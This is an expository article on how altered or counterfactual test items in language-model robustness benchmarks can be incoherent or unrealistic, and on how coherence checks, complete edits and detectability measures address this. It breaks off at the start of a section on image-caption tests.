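# Unrealistic items in robustness benchmarks: how inconsistent changes mislead, and what coherence checks and realism ratings can fix

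## What robustness tests with altered items measure

A benchmark for a language model is a set of test items with known answers, and the model's score is usually the share it gets right. The makers of a robustness benchmark also change something in each item, such as a name, a date or the wording of the question, give the changed version to the same model, and record whether the answer changes as it should. The changed version is an altered item, which many papers call a perturbed item. Researchers have built these tests from medical questions, film reviews, encyclopaedia passages and captioned pictures. They use the results to judge whether a model bases its answers on the material it is given or gets them right some other way.

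*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of robustness as part of a study of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no way to measure robustness. In the paper's reading, all of the definitions amount to stability of performance. A usable claim of robustness also has to state which aspect of performance stays stable ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what"). In tests with altered items, that aspect is usually accuracy. The change is everything the edit did to the item, which may be more than the editor intended.

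### Shortcuts and remembered facts

Test makers alter items because a high score can come from a shortcut, a rule that earns marks on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from machines and animals. Image classifiers labelled cows correctly on grassland but failed when the cow stood on a beach, because grass had predicted cows so well in the training pictures. In an anecdote from the early 1990s, rats in a maze seemed to tell apart subtle shades of paint, despite their crude colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do the task once the experimenters controlled for odour. Altering a test item likewise changes the feature that the suspected shortcut depends on, so that test makers can measure how much the score drops.

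With language models, the usual concern is that they answer from memory instead of the text, using facts they learned in training (papers call these facts parametric memory). If a model is given an encyclopaedia passage about the first Moon landing and asked who stepped onto the surface first, "Neil Armstrong" is marked correct whether or not the model used the passage. If the passage gives an invented name instead, answering from the passage produces that name, while answering from memory still produces "Neil Armstrong".

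### Two kinds of test

Some changes to a test item should not affect the answer. "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and "Water at sea level boils at what temperature?" have the same answer, so if a model gets only one of them right, the wording affected its response. Other changes should alter the answer. Suppose the question is when a town library opened, and the passage gives the year as 1987. If the test maker changes the year in the passage to 1994, the right answer becomes 1994.

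Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, called these invariance tests and directional expectation tests, and included both in a testing toolkit, CheckList. The invariance tests swapped place names in messages to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, which should not affect whether a program rates the message as positive or negative. The directional expectation tests added phrases such as "You are lame" to the end of messages, which should at least not make the rating more positive. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests with an added insult.

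Both kinds are in current use. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies typos, stray spaces, padding characters and paraphrases to existing benchmarks. In that paper, an edit counts as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information the question requires. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level edit (typos and the like) lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. The worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

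In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replace the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones. The replacements change the answers to some questions but not to others, so a single altered passage can serve for both kinds of test.

A counterfactual item is an altered item in which the editor has replaced a stated fact with a different one. The name is slightly misleading, because the new fact contradicts the original item but may be true in the world. If an editor changes a library's opening date to 1994 and the library did open in 1994, the edit has corrected the passage. A film review that an editor changes from hostile to admiring is also counterfactual, although its opinion is neither true nor false. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses separate probes for different cases. One has two copies of a passage that differ in a single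 name, number or date, with an invented value in each. Another has passages about fictional people and places. A third has passages that contradict something the model answers correctly without any text, such as the location of a famous landmark. Only this third probe guarantees a conflict with remembered facts, since the model may remember nothing about an obscure event whose date was invented.

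### The robustness gap

The usual summary of such a test is the robustness gap, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on their altered versions. If a model answers 180 of 200 original items correctly (90%) and 150 of the altered versions (75%), the gap is 15 percentage points.

A gap of 15 points can hide a good deal of movement. If the model lost 40 items that it had right and gained 10 that it had wrong, then 50 of the 200 results flipped, and it got both versions right in only 140 cases, or 70%. Papers therefore often report results item by item as well. Tighidet and colleagues compute a paired difference for each question,

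$$\Delta_i = \hat{Y}_i^{\text{fictitious}} - Y_i^{\text{factual}},$$

where $Y_i^{\text{factual}}$ is the model's performance on question $i$ with the original passage and $\hat{Y}_i^{\text{fictitious}}$ is its average over ten altered versions of that passage. A negative value is a drop, so the sign runs opposite to the robustness gap. The pairing matters. An earlier benchmark, CofCA, compared factual and fictitious material using two different sets of questions, and as Tighidet and colleagues point out, a difference in difficulty between the two sets could explain the whole of its reported gap.

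### Where the method came from

Linguists have long compared minimally different examples. Two papers from 2019 and 2020 turned this into a procedure for checking language systems, and in both, people edited the examples by hand.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise about 2,400 film reviews so that negative reviews became positive and positive ones negative. The workers were told to make the new label apply, keep the document coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" scene and raised the rating in the same passage from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of other original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, a larger model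 pretrained on a great deal of other text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Simple classifiers had learned to associate words like "romantic" with praise and "horror" with dislike. The workers had no reason to change those words, so in the revised reviews they suggested the wrong label. The paper's main aim was better training data, and the small network did well on both kinds of review once trained on both.

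*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to testing. A contrast set is a small group of variants of one test item, which experts write so that the right answer typically changes. One original item pairs two photographs with the true caption that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the caption false. Researchers who knew each dataset well wrote variants for ten datasets, in most cases taking one to three minutes per example. The largest gap was on DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a paragraph, where a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the variants. The paper also reports consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model answers every version correctly, including the original,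 which was 39.0 on DROP.

The altered items might simply have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, and none of them answered items they had written.

| Dataset | Model, original → contrast | Model gap | Humans, original → contrast | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 → 84.2 | 9.6 | 94.3 → 93.9 | 0.4 |
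| Perspectrum (arguments for and against a claim) | 90.3 → 85.7 | 4.6 | 91.5 → 90.3 | 1.2 |
| Quoref (who a phrase refers to) | 70.5 → 55.4 | 15.1 | 95.2 → 88.4 | 6.8 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 → 32.5 | 15.2 | 76.0 → 73.0 | 3.0 |

People did almost as well on the altered film reviews as on the originals, so added difficulty is a poor explanation for the model's drop there. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, a little under half of the model's loss, so harder items may explain some of the model's gap. The human samples were small, at about a hundred items per dataset. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A low score shows that a model fails near the original item, but a high score cannot confirm that it has the ability, because editors write only a few of the possible variants.

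Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and generated looser rewrites that read more naturally. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran contrast sets and CheckList tests on more than 20 models and still found sizeable gaps in robustness that increasing model size alone did not close.

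### The single-change assumption

All of these tests assume that the edit changes the intended fact and nothing else that affects the answer, though papers seldom state this assumption. When it holds, a wrong answer on the altered item is evidence about how the model handles that fact. Otherwise, the robustness gap also includes the effects of whatever else the edit changed.

Changing a fact in a test item always changes something else too, because the fact is present only as words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use a term from causal inference and call each edit a compound treatment, because it combines the factor of interest with incidental changes in wording. A tester who wants to make a patient female can swap the pronouns or state the patient's sex in the first line, and a model may react differently to the two versions although the patient is the same. In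 their experiment, changing a patient's gender flipped 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing alone flipped 14.1%.

An edit can also change too little, because editors and programs miss dependent facts, the other statements that must change for the altered fact to be true. Kaushik and colleagues describe an earlier program that swapped gendered words but left names alone, even when the name and the pronoun referred to the same person. In a sentence about a doctor called Robert, it would change "his appointment" to "her appointment" but keep the name. A model given that sentence is responding to the mismatch as well as to the change of gender.

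An edit can also make an item easier. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases did little damage and occasionally raised the scores of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). They suggested that models may be robust to paraphrase, or that another language model, which wrote the paraphrases, may have put the questions into standard phrasing that is easy for models. In their validation, 99.8% of the cases they judged had kept all the crucial information, but a question can do that and still become easier to read, so this check does not show which explanation is right.

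Even careful editing does not remove every trace of revision. Kaushik and colleagues asked for coherent documents with no needless changes, but BERT still distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Avoiding one of these failures makes the other more likely. A one-word edit keeps incidental differences small but is likely to leave dependent facts unchanged. *CRiT-QA* (2026) instead keeps the original question and replaces the whole chain of facts that leads to the answer, along with the supporting evidence. This removes one source of contradiction but makes the edit longer. Yang and colleagues expect a model's output to vary more as more of the text changes, regardless of what the change means.

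### Coherence, plausibility and realism

An altered item can itself be incoherent, implausible or unrealistic, and these flaws are easy to confuse. An item is coherent if its parts do not contradict one another, plausible if what it says could be true given ordinary knowledge of the world, and realistic if it looks like one that would occur in the setting the test represents.

Suppose a test is meant to represent questions about encyclopaedia entries, and one item uses this invented entry: "Maria Keller was born in Graz in 1921. She opened her first bakery in 1950, at the age of 29, and ran it until her death in 1999, aged 78." The tester wants to change the year of birth.

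| Altered entry | Fails |
|---|---|
| Maria Keller was born in Graz in 1926. She opened her first bakery in 1950, at the age of 29, and ran it until her death in 1999, aged 78. | Coherence |
| Maria Keller was born in Graz in 1948. She opened her first bakery in 1950, at the age of 2, and ran it until her death in 1999, aged 51. | Plausibility |
| For the purposes of this question, Maria Keller was born in Graz in 1926. She opened her first bakery in 1950, at the age of 24, and ran it until her death in 1999, aged 73. | Realism |

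Each sentence in the incoherent entry is unremarkable on its own, but the ages no longer fit the year of birth. Asked how old Keller was when she opened the bakery, a model can subtract and answer 24 or read 29 from the text, and the answer key accepts only one of these. The entry with the birth year 1948 has correct arithmetic throughout but describes a toddler running a business. The last entry is consistent and believable, but encyclopaedia entries don't open that way. Deleting its first six words makes it read like an encyclopaedia entry while keeping it consistent and believable, even though the year 1926 still differs from the original.

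The separation is only approximate. An implausible item is usually less realistic too, since encyclopaedias do not knowingly print entries about two-year-old bakers. A mistyped birth year could still produce such an entry. Real documents also contain contradictions, so an incoherent item can be realistic.

The difference matters because a rule that secures one property may do nothing for another. To protect coherence, Tighidet and colleagues require that numbers which add up to a total still do so after replacement (nine injured and five dead must make fourteen casualties) and that dates keep their order. They protect plausibility by drawing new numbers from a limited range around the old ones, so that nobody in a passage lives to be 800. None of these rules would catch the phrase "For the purposes of this question".

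Realism, unlike coherence, also depends on the setting. A typo is realistic in a message to a chatbot but unrealistic in a printed examination. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises two common ways of making altered items, inserting random words and letting a language model edit freely, because the results are often irrelevant or unlike natural data. It instead searches a dataset of real records for ones that differ from the original in only a few features, and uses those as the altered versions. These items are as realistic as the dataset they come from, but the tester is limited to the differences that happen to exist between similar records.

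## How one changed fact contradicts the rest of a passage

The invented biography below shows how many dependent facts a single edit can leave unchanged. Most of its seven sentences depend on the year in the first.

> Elin Strand was born in Bergen in 1931. Her brother Olav, born in 1928, was the elder of the family's two children. She started school in 1938, aged 7. When their father died in 1943, she was too young to work, so an aunt took her in. She joined a shipyard in 1950, aged 19, and stayed for 46 years. She retired in 1996, aged 65, and died in 2011, aged 80.

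Suppose a tester changes 1931 to 1921. The table compares a single substitution with a complete revision.

| Original statement | If only the year of birth changes | Complete revision |
|---|---|---|
| Olav, born in 1928, was the elder child | Elin is seven years older than Olav | Olav, born in 1928, was the younger child |
| Started school in 1938, aged seven | The dates make her 17 | Started school in 1928, aged seven |
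| Too young to work when her father died in 1943, so an aunt took her in | The dates make her 22 | Already working when her father died in 1943 (no aunt) |
| Joined a shipyard in 1950, aged 19 | The dates make her 29 | Joined a shipyard in 1940, aged 19 |
| Stayed for 46 years | No conflict | Stayed for 46 years |
| Retired in 1996, aged 65 | The dates make her 75 | Retired in 1986, aged 65 |
| Died in 2011, aged 80 | The dates make her 90 | Died in 2011, aged 90 |

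Six of the seven statements conflict with the new year. The exception is her 46 years at the shipyard, a total that follows from the dates she joined and retired. Different edits have different dependent facts. If the tester had changed the joining date instead, the total would be a dependent fact, but Olav's place in the family would not.

Changing only the birth year also leaves the original year easy to recover. The passage still gives her age and the date for her first day at school, her first job, her retirement and her death. Subtracting the age from the date gives 1931 in all four cases, which contradicts the one sentence that the tester changed.

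An editor who revises the whole passage to fit the new birth year still has to choose which other facts to change. The version in the table keeps the date of death and makes Elin 90, but an editor could equally keep the age of 80 and move her death to 2001, which would change the answer to a question about her age at death. The revision can also create new oddities. Elin now joins a Bergen shipyard in 1940, the year German forces occupied the city, and a real biography would probably mention the occupation.

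*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of AI agents, describes a test for dependence that also works for passages. The test removes one statement, keeps all the other evidence, and checks whether a second statement still holds. The dependence is strict if the second statement loses its support, and weak if its truth becomes uncertain or other evidence still establishes it. If the removal makes no difference, the two statements are merely related. If Elin's year of birth is removed from her biography, the other ages still show that she was about 12 when her father died, so "too young to work" depends on that year only weakly. Weak dependence is still a problem for a tester who changes the year, because the evidence that still supports the old statement contradicts the new year.

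Dependent facts don't always contain a number. In one item from *EditPropBench* (2026), a benchmark of edits to scientific manuscripts, the edit reduces a collection of documents from 215 to 80. "Medium-scale" then has to become "small-scale", and the description "neither tiny nor sprawling" no longer fits. Searching for the old number would not find either phrase.

### Kinds of clash

Arithmetic clashes are the easiest to define. For example, a stated age no longer equals the difference between two dates, or the parts no longer add up to the total. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) give the example of a patient whose lowest oxygen level is above their average.

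A changed fact can put events in an impossible order. Mase and colleagues mention people who finished high school before they were born. In Elin's biography, the elder child is now born after the younger one.

Other facts go together by definition or custom, such as a person's name, gender and nationality. Mase and colleagues give the example of someone who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, which is impossible because the county is in California. A combination that goes against custom can be unusual but still possible, as when a tester changes Elin's birthplace from Bergen to Osaka and she and her brother keep their Norwegian names.

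When a passage explains why something happened, a changed fact can break the explanation even if each statement is possible by itself. Elin's aunt could have taken in a woman of 22, but not because the woman was too young to work. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a more drastic case, an altered scenario about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The edit swapped the positions of the group in the car and the group on the pedestrian crossing but didn't change who dies. As a result, the car swerves into a concrete barrier, killing four athletes on the crossing and sparing the four inside the car.

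The remaining contradictions are with general knowledge. An altered employee record in the same paper describes an executive who earns under $3,000 a month. This is logically possible, but no executive in the source data earns that little.

These clashes also range from impossible to very unlikely. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) separates physical impossibility, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, from logical impossibility, such as graduating before being born. Mase and colleagues also describe combinations that are possible but very unlikely, such as the youngest defendant in a dataset having the most previous arrests.

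### Why real documents rarely contain such combinations

Elin's year of birth determines her age at every later event and strongly influences when she starts school, takes a job and retires. If a tester changes only the year of birth in her biography, the rest of the text still describes the effects of the original year.

Probability gives a compact way to state the problem. Let $f$ be the original fact, $f'$ the new one and $c$ the rest of the passage, which the tester leaves alone. The probability that a real document contains the new combination is

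$$P(f', c) = P(f')\,P(c \mid f').$$

Plenty of people were born in 1921, so $P(f')$ is not unusually low. The changed passage is improbable because $P(c \mid f')$, the probability of the unchanged context given the new fact, is close to zero. Hardly any biography of a person born in 1921 gives her age in 1938 as seven, though a few might, since real biographies contain mistakes.

The probability falls less steeply when the clash is milder. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of entry-level employees and 1% of executives earn under $3,000 a month. If a passage gives a salary in that range, changing "entry-level" to "executive" lowers the conditional probability of such a salary from 0.30 to 0.01. This can happen even if rank does not cause pay, because both may depend on experience. The formula covers any link between the fact and its context, regardless of which causes which.

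The direction of cause does matter when an editor decides how to repair the passage. In causal inference, an intervention sets one variable and changes only what that variable affects. The complete revision of Elin's biography follows this rule by moving the dates of her schooling and career but keeping Olav's year of birth and the date of her father's death, because her year of birth affected neither. Moving every date in the passage back by ten years would also be coherent, but it would change her brother's and father's lives as well as hers.

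### Shuffled columns and forced extrapolation

Statisticians met the same difficulty in tables of data. A common way to find out how much a trained model relies on one column, or feature, is to shuffle the values of that column among the rows and see how much the model's errors grow. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests, which combine many decision trees, in 2001. For feature $j$ and $N$ rows, the importance score is

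$$\hat{\nu}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y^n, \hat{g}(x^n_{j,\text{perm}})\big) - L\big(y^n, \hat{g}(x^n)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the model, $y^n$ the true outcome for row $n$, $L$ the size of the prediction error, and $x^n_{j,\text{perm}}$ the row after shuffling. This is a robustness gap in terms of errors instead of accuracy, and each shuffled row is the counterpart of an item with one substituted fact.

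Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, argue against measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its values when features depend on one another. Shuffling then produces rows unlike any in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, or predict where it has little or no data. The 2019 version of the paper shows how this distorts the importance scores. In one simulation, the outcome depends only on the first feature, but a second feature closely tracks it. When the two disagree in a shuffled row, a tree in a random forest predicts from training rows that resemble the new one in either feature. Shuffling the second feature therefore changes the predictions, and the feature appears to matter although it has no effect on the outcome. The researchers found a different problem when they trained 100 small neural networks on data of this kind.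 The networks' predictions varied far more away from the data than near it, which can also inflate the importance scores.

The distortion also appears in real data. Shuffling temperature made it look important in a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. When the researchers trained a new forest after shuffling temperature and then measured the loss of accuracy, temperature looked quite unimportant.

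One remedy is to draw the replacement value from $P(X_j \mid X_{-j})$, the distribution of the feature given all the others in the row, instead of from the whole column. This requires an extra model of how the features depend on one another, which can be wrong. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) compares shuffling methods on two features with a correlation of 0.95. Free shuffling scattered points far from the originals. An established method of restricted shuffling brought them closer but still left some outside the range of the data, and the paper's own variant kept them all inside. That variant's guarantee holds only if a Gaussian copula describes how the features vary together.

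Restricted shuffling also changes what the score measures. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect predictor and squared errors, free and restricted shuffling estimate different quantities. The restricted score reflects only the information in a feature that the other features do not supply, so it shrinks as the feature becomes more correlated with them.

In Elin's biography, 1931 is the only birth year that fits her ages and the dates of the other events. A tester who wants to change only that year and keep the passage coherent therefore has no other value to choose. A tester can change a single fact coherently only where the rest of the passage allows more than one value for it.

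The parallel with language models is limited. Mase and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to locate the exact edge of a data distribution, even for tables, and language models learn from text that includes fiction and mistakes. We cannot infer the size of the distortion in a benchmark from its size in simulated forests. The same confusion arises in both, though, because a score on improbable inputs combines the model's reliance on the changed fact with its response to strange input. Mase and colleagues cite a case where this is deliberately exploited. A program can make unfair predictions for real people and still pass as fair, because two popular explanation methods also query it on artificial combinations, where it behaves differently.

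### A formal list of what must change

Researchers who work on knowledge editing have defined which other facts must change when one fact does. Knowledge editing gives a language model a new answer to one question, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for, without retraining it from scratch. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out that when Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. They write a fact as a triplet $(e, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, here Messi, team and Inter Miami. An edit $\delta$ replaces the object, and its ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of all triplets that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit.

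An edit's severity is the number of triplets in this set. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it affects the Colosseum's country, the city's language and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects little beyond facts about his family. In a test passage, the edit can conflict only with the dependent facts that the passage states, but the same reasoning suggests choosing facts with few consequences.

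Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, covers both the facts an edit should change and those it should leave alone. If Prince gains a brother, the brother gains Prince as a sibling, and the answer to "who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" changes too, because Prince founded it. The new brother must also be included when a question uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson, and the answer to a question about his siblings' professions changes. His existing sister and his mother stay the same. For each of 54 relations, the researchers listed by hand the relations that depend on it. For example, a change of mother may change a person's siblings, aunts and uncles. They tested consequences no more than two steps from the edited fact, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

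The editing methods of 2023 averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests, depending on the model and the set of facts. Cohen and colleagues also left the model unedited and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", which is close to presenting an altered item. With this prompt, GPT-3 averaged 77.7% on edits to well-known subjects but only 31.0% on logical consequences, partly because it declined to answer about half of a sample of such questions.

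Later editing methods still miss many dependent facts. In *SUIT* (2025), after edits to well-known subjects, three methods got 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, count both missed changes and unwanted ones. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, an older open model, editing made about 63% of the required changes and disturbed about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. These figures concern changes to a model's parameters, so they do not show how well a current model would revise a passage, but they do show why an editor needs both a list of what must change and a list of what must not.

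*ThinkEval* (2025) offers a stopping rule. It counts an edit as deep up to $n$ steps if the old fact cannot be derived from the remaining facts in $n$ or fewer reasoning steps. In Elin's biography, the single substitution fails this test at $n = 1$, because one subtraction recovers 1931.

### Minimal and complete edits

A minimal edit changes as little text as possible, so that any change in the model's answer must come from the new fact or from its conflict with the old context. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses such edits in simulated conversations where a user gives a wrong detail and later corrects it. A checking model accepts a wrong detail only if it replaces one value and leaves the surrounding wording intact. It would reject "48 of her closest friends" as a replacement for "48", because the phrase adds information. This strictness does little harm in a short request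 with few dependent facts, but in Elin's biography it guarantees six contradictions.

A complete edit removes the contradictions but no longer isolates a single change. If a model answers differently after the full revision, the cause may be the new year of birth, the missing aunt, the changed career dates or the amount of new text. Causal inference distinguishes a variable's direct effect, with everything downstream held fixed, from its total effect, with everything downstream allowed to change. Minimal edits are meant to measure the direct effect and complete edits the total effect, so their robustness gaps may differ even if both tests are sound.

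How much of a passage to change depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. To test whether a model reads a date from the page, a tester can change only the date, provided the passage mentions nothing else tied to it. To test whether the model can reason through the consequences of a different date, the tester needs a passage in which those consequences hold.

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) targets one piece of evidence with each edit to a clinical case, but lets the editor make further changes where the case repeats the same fact or directly contradicts the new one. This rule covers a fever that appears in both the history and the examination. It may not cover a treatment that made sense only because of the fever, since the treatment does not directly contradict the fever's absence. Of 636 eligible records, 626 survived construction and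 verification, but the mechanical checks cover things like format, exact matches with the source and leaked answers, so they would not catch a leftover treatment like this.

### Neighbouring records instead of edits

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids editing in its main experiments. The study tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, which requires many pairs of similar questions. Earlier work created these pairs by changing one concept at a time. When the researchers applied such a method to their own data, it produced the crash and the underpaid executive described above, as well as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In each case, the method changed one concept but left related ones unchanged.

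The paper also objects that changing one feature at a time would not fully test how a model may combine features, even if every edited record were coherent. For example, a model may treat a low salary differently for a new employee than for an established one.

The researchers therefore looked for pairs that already existed. They sorted numerical values into bands, such as ages from 40 to 50, and removed duplicate records. For each remaining record, they searched for others that differed in at most two features. They skipped any record with fewer than ten such neighbours, balanced the outcomes within each group, and used a template to turn the records into sentences. Together with a separate procedure for the self-driving car scenarios, this produced 7,000 pairs from seven datasets.

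When a neighbour differs from the original in more than one feature, the effect of each feature can't be isolated. In one pair, the original is a never-married white woman and the neighbour is a divorced black woman, with every other feature the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted an income above $50,000 for the original but not for the neighbour. The pair shows that race, marital status or the two together affected the answer, but not which. Neighbours that differ in a single feature would settle this, but there are fewer of them.

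Mase and colleagues also use only observed records, and the problem is worse with their method. It can assign importance to a variable the model never received, such as race, because that variable is associated with others the model did receive. They consider this useful for detecting unfairness but acknowledge that it is controversial. It is a drawback for a tester who wants to know which fact the model used.

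Requiring ten neighbours also removes unusual cases, such as patients with rare combinations of symptoms, where a robustness test might be most informative. The bands also hide differences within them. Some of the records aren't real: the paper lists its employee data as synthetic, and its researchers generated the car scenarios with a program.

The method also needs data in a table, because an ordinary passage seldom has another passage that differs from it in two facts and matches it in everything else. For a set of written questions about social bias, the researchers went back to having a language model make the edits, but also told it that the results must be possible.

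## Measuring whether altered items can be detected, and whether detection earns marks

If a tester changes only the year of birth in Elin Strand's biography, four of her stated ages no longer match the dates, and a model that compares them can detect the alteration. This distorts a benchmark's scores only if the altered items contain a cue (a feature more common in them than in the originals), the cue predicts the answer that earns the mark, and the model uses the cue when it answers.

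Suppose the tester asks true-or-false questions about many such biographies, and every altered one has mismatched ages. If "true" is the right answer for half of the altered items, detecting the mismatch does not help a model choose. But if every edit turns a true statement into a false one, a model could get every altered item right by answering "false" whenever the ages don't match. Even then, a model might never compare the ages, or might detect the mismatch and still work out its answer from the passage. A tester therefore has to check whether the cue distinguishes altered items from the originals, whether it predicts the correct answer, and whether changing it changes the model's answers.

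### Telling altered items from originals

The cheapest measure is text likelihood. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Adding the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of a text $C$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

$$\log P(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

An odd combination of facts usually lowers a text's log-likelihood, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Extra length lowers it too, because each token adds another negative number, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens. Likelihood measures how surprising a text is, not whether it contradicts itself, so an unusual but correct name can lower it as much as an impossible date.

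A tester can also train a classifier on examples labelled "original" or "altered" and measure its accuracy on new examples. The classifier may use cues that nobody thought to look for. Kaushik and colleagues did this with BERT on their film reviews. People can judge the examples instead, though more slowly.

The best accuracy any detector could reach depends on how much the two kinds of item differ. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that an original item has the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that an altered item does. The total variation distance between them is

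$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. With equal numbers of originals and altered items, the best strategy is to choose the more probable label for each text. Since the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, the accuracy of this strategy is

$$A^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\{P(x), Q(x)\} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

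Suppose that ages and dates conflict in 60% of altered biographies and, because of ordinary mistakes, in 2% of originals. A detector that labels a biography altered whenever its ages and dates conflict correctly classifies 60% of the altered items and 98% of the originals, or 79% overall. The distance is therefore at least $2 \times 0.79 - 1 = 0.58$. By the same calculation, BERT's 77.3% accuracy implies a distance of at least about 0.55 between original and revised reviews.

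These are only lower limits, because a classifier that scores 50% may have missed a cue that a better one would detect. Nobody can calculate the exact distance for real passages, since the sum covers every possible text. The formula assumes that the detector is given one item at a time. If it is given an original and its altered version together, as in many multiple-choice tests, its best possible accuracy is at least as high as with a single item.

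### Testing whether a cue predicts the answer

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives too little of an item to solve it properly, such as a question without its passage or two captions without their picture. If the baseline scores above chance, the part it receives contains a shortcut to the marked answer, but the score doesn't identify which feature provides the shortcut. A score at chance may only mean that the baseline is weak.

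In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a test that identifies individual features, such as words, that predict the answer. They argue that no single word should do so in a benchmark of language understanding. "Amazing" appears more often in admiring film reviews than in hostile ones, and a company that only wants to sort reviews can reasonably use this. But the word can be sarcastic or follow a "not", so a model that relies on it alone has not shown that it understands the review.

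For each word, the test compares $\hat{p}$, the share of its appearances that go with a given answer, with $p_0$, the share expected if the word carried no information. If the word appears $n$ times, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers, and the word "never" appears 900 times, 540 of them in items whose answer is "false". Then $\hat{p}$ is 0.6, $p_0$ is 0.5, and $z$ is $0.1/0.0167$, or 6. A dataset with thousands of different words will contain some high values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. For 28,000 words and a 1% risk of any false alarm, the threshold is about 5, and "never" exceeds it. If "never" had the same 60% share but appeared only 400 times, $z$ would be 4, below the threshold.

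Common words can therefore fail the test with only a slight imbalance. The researchers applied it to SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words that appeared too often with one answer included "nobody", which almost always signalled a contradiction, and ordinary words like "for" and "to".

More data does not remove such an imbalance if the writers keep the same habits. In the paper's model of bias, a writer discards a fraction $r$ of the items that pair a certain word with one of two answers, which raises the other answer's share of the items containing that word from one half to $1/(2 - r)$. Discarding a third of the "true" items that contain "never" produces the 60% in the example. As the dataset grows, that share stays at 60% while $z$ increases.

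Editing existing items can remove the imbalance or preserve it. An editor leaves most words in place, so if half of the edits change the answer, a word that used to go with "true" will go with "true" and "false" about equally often. The paper checked this on the 2020 contrast sets. For yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the share of edits that changed the answer was calculated for each word, and the median was 43%. Almost no words in the edited items failed the test. For film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the edited items showed no apparent improvement. The researchers offer the 50% rule only as a guideline, because its proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is unrealistic for human editors.

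### SugarCrepe and the captions that gave themselves away

Detecting altered items earns marks most clearly in tests of image captions. A model trained on pictures and text may recognise a horse and some grass without identifying which is eating the other. To test this, researchers show the model a picture with two captions, one correct and one slightly altered to make it incorrect, and ask it to choose the correct one. A model that can tell which caption was altered can therefore choose correctly.

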